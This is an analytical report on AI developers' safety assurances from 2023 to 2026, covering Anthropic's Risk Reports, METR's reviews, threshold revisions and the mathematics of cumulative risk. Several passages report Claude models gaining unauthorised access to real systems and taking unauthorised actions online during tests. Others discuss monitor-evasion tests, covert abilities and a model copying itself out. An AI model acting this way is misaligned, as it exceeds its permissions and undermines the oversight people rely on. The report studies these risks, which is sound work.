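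The update also shows that a new model's good alignment is not enough to carry a safety judgement over. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable, and people gave it more independence, so any harmful action it took could do more damage.

### True assurances and justified ones

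An assurance that risk is low is true if the risk really is low. It is justified if the evidence available when the developer gives it is good enough to support it. An assurance can have either property without the other.

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews, but for different reasons. It found the combined evidence in the pilot report strong enough to support the conclusion, though it asked Anthropic to specify which pieces were critical. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It kept that reservation when it reviewed the revised report.

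The gap between truth and justification was widest in the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not automate all of the company's research. Since the model scored near the maximum on many of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so.

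METR found several problems with this survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five people at first gave more worrying answers. Three thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but one of them never directly answered the question. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it worried that people might feel pushed towards reassuring answers when the company followed up only with those who had given worrying ones.

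METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. For example, models might run and analyse every experiment while humans only chose the general direction. Showing that a model cannot fully replace researchers does not rule this out.

METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release. METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any key field of research. Anthropic had also given METR useful private evidence, but METR did not think this was enough without the outside evidence.

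So the rating was probably true, but the published evidence did not justify it. That hardly matters for judging whether Opus 4.6 caused a catastrophe by automating research, but it is a serious problem for the next model, because the developer has to make the release decision before months of public use can make up for a weak assessment. Experience with Opus 4.6 can help only to the extent that the next model resembles it, and Mythos Preview differed from it more than Anthropic's new models usually differ from their predecessors.

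Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a blog post arguing that current assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, a correct "low risk" rating is weak evidence that the assessment was good, since a careless assessor would have reached the same answer. An assessor's skill will matter most once some models are dangerous.

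### How small steps add up

Even if every comparison between consecutive models is sound, the last model in a series can be very different from the first. Suppose a developer thoroughly assesses Model 0, and each later model is 20% more capable than the one before. After n steps, the latest model is 1.2ⁿ times as capable as Model 0. The table applies two possible rules to this series. The first lets a model inherit the safety judgement if it is at most 25% more capable than its predecessor, while the second requires it to be at most 50% more capable than Model 0.

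| Model | Capability (Model 0 = 1) | Within 25% of the previous model? | Within 50% of Model 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.44 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.73 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2.07 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 2.49 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 2.99 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 3.58 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 4.30 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 5.16 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 6.19 | Yes | No |

Under the first rule, Model 10 inherits a judgement about a model with less than a sixth of its capability. Under the second, the developer has to do a new assessment at Model 3. If it then uses Model 3 as the new reference, it will need further assessments at Models 6 and 9.

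Now suppose that catastrophe requires five times the capability of Model 0. Model 9 is the first to reach that threshold, but the step from Model 8 to Model 9 is no larger than any other. Someone who compares only neighbouring models cannot tell that this step crosses the threshold.

Real capability is not a single number, and the 20% is arbitrary. Steps can also be larger. The task time horizon grew by a factor of about 1.5 from o3 to GPT-5, and ten steps of that size would multiply it by about 58.

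Anthropic's load-bearing claims used both kinds of comparison. The fivefold limit on training applied to the step from the most recent model the report covered, so the starting point could move. Three successive fourfold increases would each have stayed within the limit, yet together they would have multiplied the amount of training by 64. The limit of three months' progress in reasoning always referred to Opus 4, so enforcing it would have stopped such a chain early.

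In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the three-month limit but measured it from Opus 4.6. A developer can reasonably change the reference model if it has thoroughly assessed the new one, because fresh evidence then replaces the inherited judgement. Anthropic had run many new tests on Opus 4.6 but had also relied partly on its resemblance to Opus 4.5, so the new judgement still depended in part on earlier ones. Anthropic also added a limit that stays the same for every later model. It would treat a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, as a clear reason for concern.

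A fixed limit is useful only if crossing it has consequences. For one set of AI research tests, Anthropic had set a limit of 0.6, above which the tests could no longer rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore rested its conclusion mainly on the staff survey, though the score did not prove that the model could do a researcher's job. In the survey, nobody thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. This is some evidence against a sudden leap, but steps that never grow can still add up to a large gain. In the table, no step is larger than the one before it, and Model 10 is still six times as capable as Model 0.

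## How have developers' assurances changed since 2023?

In 2023, developers reported that their models could not do the dangerous tasks that testers gave them. By 2025, developers could no longer rule out some of those capabilities and relied on safeguards to keep the risk low.

### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported tests of whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, ran the tests on early versions of the model. The testers gave GPT-4 a program that let it run code, work through problems step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. In its system card, OpenAI described the model as "ineffective" at autonomous replication in these preliminary tests. The evidence was weak because the testers did not train the model further for the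 tasks and never had the final version, which could take in longer texts. OpenAI released the model without further training for the tasks or tests of the final version, though it acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both.

The first safety policies made release depend on findings like this. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed current models at level 2. Models at that level showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but their help was either too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model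 could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models".

Within 15 months, all three companies had qualified that kind of claim for biological weapons. Anthropic did so on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections, which include filters on dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give novices serious help with weapons, but it considered this result too close to its limit to dismiss.

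OpenAI took the same step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. Google DeepMind's framework already had an early-warning level below each critical level, and in August the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early-warning level lets a developer acknowledge that a model is close to dangerous without having to decide whether it has reached the critical level.

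| Date | Developer and model | The claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | "Ineffective" at autonomous replication in preliminary tests |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Claude models of the day | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but no meaningful help with catastrophe |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, models of the day | Severe risks are out of reach |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, deep research | "On the cusp" of helping novices to make known biological weapons |
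| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Impossible to rule out clearly that it helps with weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology, without definitive evidence that it is |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | At the early-warning level for weapons |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, models of summer 2025 | Risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible" |
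| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold for automated AI research, but ruling it out is getting harder |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, models of July 15 | Misalignment risk "low", no longer "very low" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, company as a whole | Threshold for accelerated AI progress met |

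The new wording shifts the burden of proof. An ambiguous test result favours release under existing safeguards if a developer needs evidence of danger before it acts, but triggers stronger safeguards if the developer has to rule danger out. The precautionary classifications of 2025 are therefore not proof that the models had become dangerous, since a weak test could produce the same classification.

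The same change later occurred in assurances about automated AI research, where safeguards help less. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its assurance would not rest on the capability judgement alone.

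### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, on August 14, 2026. It covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, 30 days earlier, which is the longest delay the company's policy allows. Anthropic's assessment of overall risk was slightly worse than before, partly because of new models and partly because the company had found mistakes in its older assurances.

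The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious mistake. Anthropic introduced its biological weapons filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and conversed with its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with few resources.

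The safeguards Anthropic relied on to release Opus 4 therefore had a gap from the first month. The February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February for known chemical and biological weapons as "low", rather than the "very low" it originally published.

To find out whether anyone had used the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent through the affected platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They would not have seen anything the model failed to flag. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased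 real-world risk, but took it as a sign that other, similar problems probably existed. That inference matters more for later assurances than the gap itself, because the gap involved no new model or ability. The February rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, and nobody outside the company could have known.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings for a different reason. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose "low" to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents. In three, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside partner's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In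 the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

Anthropic found another case in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had therefore called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" without knowing about an incident that had already happened. It had missed the case in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

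In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own reasoning does not support rating overall misalignment risk "very low". Anthropic divides its case for low misalignment risk into eight claims. The last rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as poisoned training data, as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but concedes that Anthropic does not strictly define any of these terms. Anthropic also acknowledges that several of its claims would fail if the first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, were false. Direct evidence for that claim is hard to gather, since a model with such abilities could hide them.

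Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it check the draft for omissions. The published review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but did not revise the report to address them in more detail. A review by the developer's own model is not independent, but this one gave readers information that the main text had left out.

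### Automated research and Model 2

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR, however, records that the February report had argued for "very low". Going by the published wording, the rating rose one step and Anthropic also became less confident in it.

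Anthropic reported that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's products, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturated, meaning models scored so high that, as Webull reported, the tests no longer captured improvements.

To replace them, Anthropic used a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It leaves out problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so a difference of a few points may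 mean little, but Model 2's lead is larger.

The August report covered Model 2, whereas the February report had left out Mythos Preview. Model 2 was included even though it was for internal use and Anthropic had no plan to release it. It was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, a gap that Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. It also had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release, although Anthropic held a shorter review before giving staff wide access.

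### Low risk, but perhaps past the warning line

METR had far more evidence for its review of the August report's section on automated research than for its review of the section on misalignment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

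In its November 5 review, METR agreed that the models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Both judgements can be true because Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning. The catastrophe it has in mind is AI research speeding itself up until a single year brings gains equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion.

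The public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version's central estimate was just under two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but it sounds much further from the threshold than 1.97 does. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. METR mainly objected that Anthropic's wording had concealed how close the estimate was to the threshold. By the time readers learned this, almost four months had passed since the July 15 coverage date.

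Anthropic then changed its position in successive versions of a document for investors. In the October 26 version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, a judgement based on expectation, and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

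Zinner points out that a threshold based on expectation lets a developer act sooner than one based on benchmark scores, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the scores show it. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. Outsiders cannot check the evidence for this determination or whether Anthropic could have made it sooner.

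Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic was already past the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In Cotra's reading, METR's findings met both of the policy's main conditions because progress had roughly doubled and automation plausibly explained much of the increase.

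### Did the yardsticks move?

An assurance that a model is below a threshold is only as informative as the threshold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have revised theirs several times:

| Date | Developer | Change | Developer's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Accepted that its tests could not establish the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy | Its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence |
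| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the one for AI research in two | To clarify which abilities need the strongest safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion; abolished the levels "low" and "medium" | Other policies cover persuasion; the lower levels played no part in its safety work |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that level 3 security must stop | Described as a minor revision |
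| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause training | Pausing alone makes little sense if competitors press ahead |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Specified that "doubling" means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To track the danger more closely |

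Early thresholds were crude, and some revisions improved them. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous, but it offered no protection because nobody could measure it. OpenAI's 2025 framework set fixed baselines, which stop a series of small steps from passing unnoticed. It compares a model's help with weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its effect on AI research to researchers' productivity in 2024.

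Anthropic and OpenAI also downgraded autonomous replication, the danger that the GPT-4 testers had looked for in 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic made signs of it a reason for more testing instead of stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics in April 2025. METR kept it as one of its two threat models.

The timing of other changes is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first had to meet that standard. The only insiders the standard had not required it to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, and the change extended this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic adjusted the standard to match the security it had, though it may be sensible to concede that a company cannot yet stop such people.

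The weapons threshold raises the same problem more sharply. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers to create new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concedes that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds them below the new threshold. These models might well have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic can reply that "significant help" was too vague to identify the models that matter, since textbooks can also help attackers. Mowshowitz accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways AI could contribute to a new weapon.

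AI research would reach a threshold of doubled productivity much earlier than one of doubled progress. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about four to nine times faster for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast. More computing power also drives progress, so algorithms alone would have to improve about two to three times faster to double the overall rate. The estimate assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, in which case labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Anthropic maintains that it had always meant progress, so by its account the April revision only clarified the existing threshold.

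The baseline for measuring progress also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic used the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect one week before the coverage date of the August report, instead uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025. If so, the 2025 pace can count towards the baseline, and Anthropic would have to double it to reach the threshold. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of AI, but it means that a company could progress at more than twice its 2018 to 2024 pace and still report that it had not met the threshold.

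Mowshowitz objects to this pattern. A threshold is meant to commit a developer to a response before it has a product to release and a motive to explain the result away. If the developer changes the threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, outsiders lose the warning. Mowshowitz accepts some loosening, because companies that could never loosen a rule would avoid strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. He also expects companies to act on a clear danger even if a model is technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. That is a reason to trust their judgement, but if outsiders rely on that judgement, the written threshold adds little assurance.

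Anthropic's November announcement is evidence that its revised thresholds can still be met. The consequences of meeting one have changed more. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the earlier policy would have required Anthropic to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain of safety. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and scan the logs for threats, attempt ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and improve its own search for ways around its safeguards. It describes stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI considers it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not honour. When Anthropic announced that it had met the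 threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

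## Can many small one-step risks add up to a large one?

Each assurance that developers have issued since 2023 covers one model or a few months. Even if a developer rated the risk correctly every time, the total risk over ten years could still be high. The total risk depends on the number of periods, whether the risk rises or falls from one to the next, and whether all the assessments could be wrong for the same reason.

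### From one-step risk to cumulative risk

One-step risk is the probability of catastrophe within one assurance period, given that none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole series of periods. It is easiest to calculate from the chance of getting through every period safely.

Suppose the one-step risk is 1% in the first period and 2% in the second. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.99 in the first period and, if that period passes safely, 0.98 in the second, so the chance of avoiding one in both is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. The cumulative risk is 1 − 0.9702, or 2.98%. This is slightly less than the sum of the two risks, 3%, because the second risk applies only if the first period passed without a catastrophe.

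For n periods with one-step risks p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the same reasoning gives:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In symbols, this is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), or 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if the one-step risk is always p. The table applies this formula to a developer that issues a new assurance every quarter.

| One-step risk | After 4 steps (1 year) | After 20 steps (5 years) | After 40 steps (10 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
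| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 87.1% |

These percentages are only illustrative, since ratings such as "low" come without numbers. But "low" could cover both 0.1% and 1%, which over ten years would compound to a 4% and a 33% chance of catastrophe, respectively.

The length of each assurance period matters too. Over ten years, a 1% risk per year adds up to about 10%, a 1% risk per quarter to about 33%, and a 1% risk per month to about 70%. A developer that shortens its assurance periods but keeps the same standard for each one is therefore accepting more risk per year. More developers also raise the total risk. If four companies each ran an independent risk of 0.1% per quarter, the cumulative risk over ten years would be about 15%, compared with about 4% for one company.

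One-step risk may also grow as models become more capable. Suppose it is 0.1% for each of the first four steps and doubles every four steps after that, so that steps 17 to 20 carry 1.6% each. The cumulative risk after 20 steps is about 12%, and half of it comes from the last four. If the doubling continued for another 20 steps, the cumulative risk would exceed 99%. Nobody knows whether risk grows like this. METR's task time horizons have doubled more than once a year, but better safeguards could keep risk from growing as fast.

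### When the total stays below certainty

If the one-step risk stays constant, however small, catastrophe becomes practically certain over enough steps. Toby Ord makes this point about humanity's long-term survival in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of its potential.

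For a series without end, the cumulative risk stays below 100% only if the one-step risks add up to a finite number and none of them is itself 100%. Two inequalities explain why:

- For any p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p). The chance of getting through all the steps is therefore at most e^(−sum of the risks). If the sum grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero.
- For any p up to one half, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p). If the sum is finite, only finitely many steps can have risks above one half, and the chance of getting through all the others is at least e^(−2 × their sum), which is more than zero.

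In Ord's example, the one-step risks add up to 10%, so the total risk cannot exceed 10%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at each step, the one-step risks add up to 2%, and the total risk stays just below 2%.

Small risks can add up to a large one even if the risk shrinks towards zero with each step. Suppose the risk at each step is 1% divided by the step number, so the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

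| Number of steps | 1% every time | 1%, falling by a tenth each step | 1% divided by the step number | 1%, halving each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 9.5% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| No end | 100% | 9.5% | 100% | 2.0% |

"Eventually" can be a very long time. If the risk at each step is 1% divided by the step number, the cumulative risk reaches 50% only after nearly 10³⁰ steps, and for the first thousand steps this series is safer than Ord's. For ten years of quarterly assurances, the size of the sum matters much more than whether it would stay finite if the series never ended. The finite-sum condition matters for people who care whether humanity survives for millions of years.

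### When the steps share an error

The formula is exact if each one-step risk is conditional on no catastrophe having happened so far. People often use the first period's risk for every later period instead, which treats the steps as independent. Successive assurances are rarely independent, because the same company usually produces them with similar tests.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's testing method cannot detect some danger. Each step carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if the method has this flaw, and no risk otherwise. The first step then carries a risk of 5% × 20% = 1%. Treating forty such steps as independent gives a total risk of 33%, but the true total can never exceed 5%, because the other 95% of cases carry no risk however many steps there are. The total risk after n steps is 5% × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

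| Step | One-step risk, given no catastrophe so far | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk if every step carried an independent 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 0.0002% | 5.0% | 33.1% |

The one-step risk falls because each safe step makes it less likely that the method is blind. This inference is easy only because the example fixes the risk at either 20% or zero.

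Assuming independence can also understate the total risk. Suppose that exactly one of a developer's next 100 models has a fatal flaw, and nobody knows which. Each model has a 1% chance of being the flawed one. The chance that the flawed model is among the first forty is 40%, but treating the models' risks as independent would give 33%.

In all these cases, the cumulative risk is at most the sum of the one-step risks. The chance that the first catastrophe happens at a given step is the chance of reaching that step without a catastrophe multiplied by the one-step risk, so it can't be more than the one-step risk. Adding these chances over all the steps gives the cumulative risk.

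But this is true only of the real risks, and an assessor's ratings may leave something out. In the example of the blind method, an assessor who never considered that the method might be blind would report a risk of zero each time. The forty reported risks would add up to zero, while the real total is almost 5%. Issuing more assurances with the same method would not reveal the problem, but using a different method might.

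Assuming independence can also overstate the total risk because people react to warnings. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, considers a company that runs many AI systems, any of which might attempt something catastrophic. It rejects 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as a model of this risk, partly because developers may see failed attempts. If they caught one system competently trying to copy itself out of the company, they would probably watch all similar systems more closely. The risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches an attempt.

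The same reasoning can apply to successive models. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a 4% chance of a failed attempt that leads the developer to fix the problem permanently. The catastrophe comes before the fix in one case out of five, so the total risk is about 17% after forty steps and never exceeds 20%, however long the series. This depends on a failed attempt happening first, and on the developer recognising it and fixing the problem for good. If a model could hide its failures, much of the benefit would be lost.

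An assurance that risk is "below 1%" sets an upper limit on the risk but doesn't estimate it. If forty such assurances are all correct, the cumulative risk is below 33.1%, but it could be far lower. With a true risk of 0.01% per step, it would be 0.4%. Critics therefore can't combine the limits to conclude that the chance of catastrophe is one in three, and developers can't use the assurances to show that the ten-year risk is small, since it could be close to 33%.

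### Risk budgets

A risk budget divides an acceptable cumulative risk among the steps. If the shares add up to no more than the budget and each step stays within its share, the total risk stays within the budget too, because it can't exceed the sum of the one-step risks. A budget of 1% split evenly over forty quarters allows 0.025% per quarter, or one chance in 4,000, so an assurance of "below 1%" each quarter is forty times too loose.

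Clinical trials have a similar problem. Researchers look at the data several times during a trial, partly so they can stop early if a treatment clearly works. Each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Successive looks at one trial share data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

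*Interim analysis* (Demets and Lan, 1994) reviews alpha spending, a method in which researchers fix the total false-positive rate and use part of it each time they look at the data. If the total is 5% and they use it in proportion to the data collected, a look after a fifth of the data may use 1%, a second look at the halfway point another 1.5%, and the final analysis the remaining 2.5%. According to Penn State's course page *Alpha Spending Function approach*, statisticians developed the method because earlier ones required them to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. Alpha spending removes both requirements, which would suit AI developers, who can't say years ahead how many models they will release or when.

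A statistician, however, can calculate the chance of a false positive and set the threshold for each look to match its share of the budget. Nobody can yet measure whether a new model's risk of causing catastrophe is 0.025% or 0.25%, so a developer could report staying within its budget without knowing whether it had. A trial also has a planned end, which a developer may not have. Such a developer could allot half of the remaining budget to each step, which would keep the total within 1% indefinitely, but the tenth step would get only about 0.001%.

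Some risk budgets don't limit risk over time. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for continually estimating AI risk, divides its budget among a system's data, hardware and models, and tracks how much each uses at every moment. It warns that unused budget in one part can mask an overrun in another, and that the budget must leave room for errors in how the total risk was divided. A limit that applies at each moment can still allow a large total. For example, a system with a 1% risk every quarter would always meet a quarterly limit of 1%, but its cumulative risk after ten years would be 33%.

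Ord calls for a "strict risk budget over our entire future", with each generation using only a small part. One objection is that people today have little control over most of that future. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that focusing on cumulative risk can make enormous tasks look small. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of surviving another billion years, the risk in each century would have to fall to about one or two in a million. Thorstad prefers to study the risk in nearby periods, which people can affect. This objection is weaker over ten years, because a company that releases a model now will probably influence the next several models too.

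### Could the risk peak and then fall?

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving the next ten. People who believe present risk is this high can expect a long future only if they think it will later drop. The time of perils hypothesis is the idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer afterward. People often trace it to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

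In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis supports great hopes for the future only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Even if the later risk were only 1% per century, humanity would probably not survive more than a few hundred centuries.

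Ord gives two reasons why risk might keep falling without ever greater effort. Some measures, such as institutions that manage dangerous technologies, reduce risk in many periods at once, and humanity may eventually run out of new technologies to invent. Thorstad is sceptical that risk will fall far enough. People usually think risk is high now because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their argument lacks detail. If a country with 5% of the world's population started to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

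Economics offers a more precise mechanism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a planner who can give up some consumption to make the world safer. Their main equation is:

risk per unit of time = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows, and α and β set how strongly each affects risk. Better technology raises both risk and possible consumption. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so at first the planner sacrifices no consumption and the risk rises. As society gets richer, extra consumption improves people's lives less and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the risk can fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

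The curve leads to lasting safety only under certain conditions:

- Safety spending has to be effective enough. In the model, β must be greater than α, so that society can reduce risk by putting all its additional wealth into safety without consuming less than before.
- The value of extra consumption has to fall fast enough as people get richer. Just at the boundary, risk falls in proportion to 1 divided by time, and catastrophe is still certain. This is the continuous version of dividing 1% by the step number.
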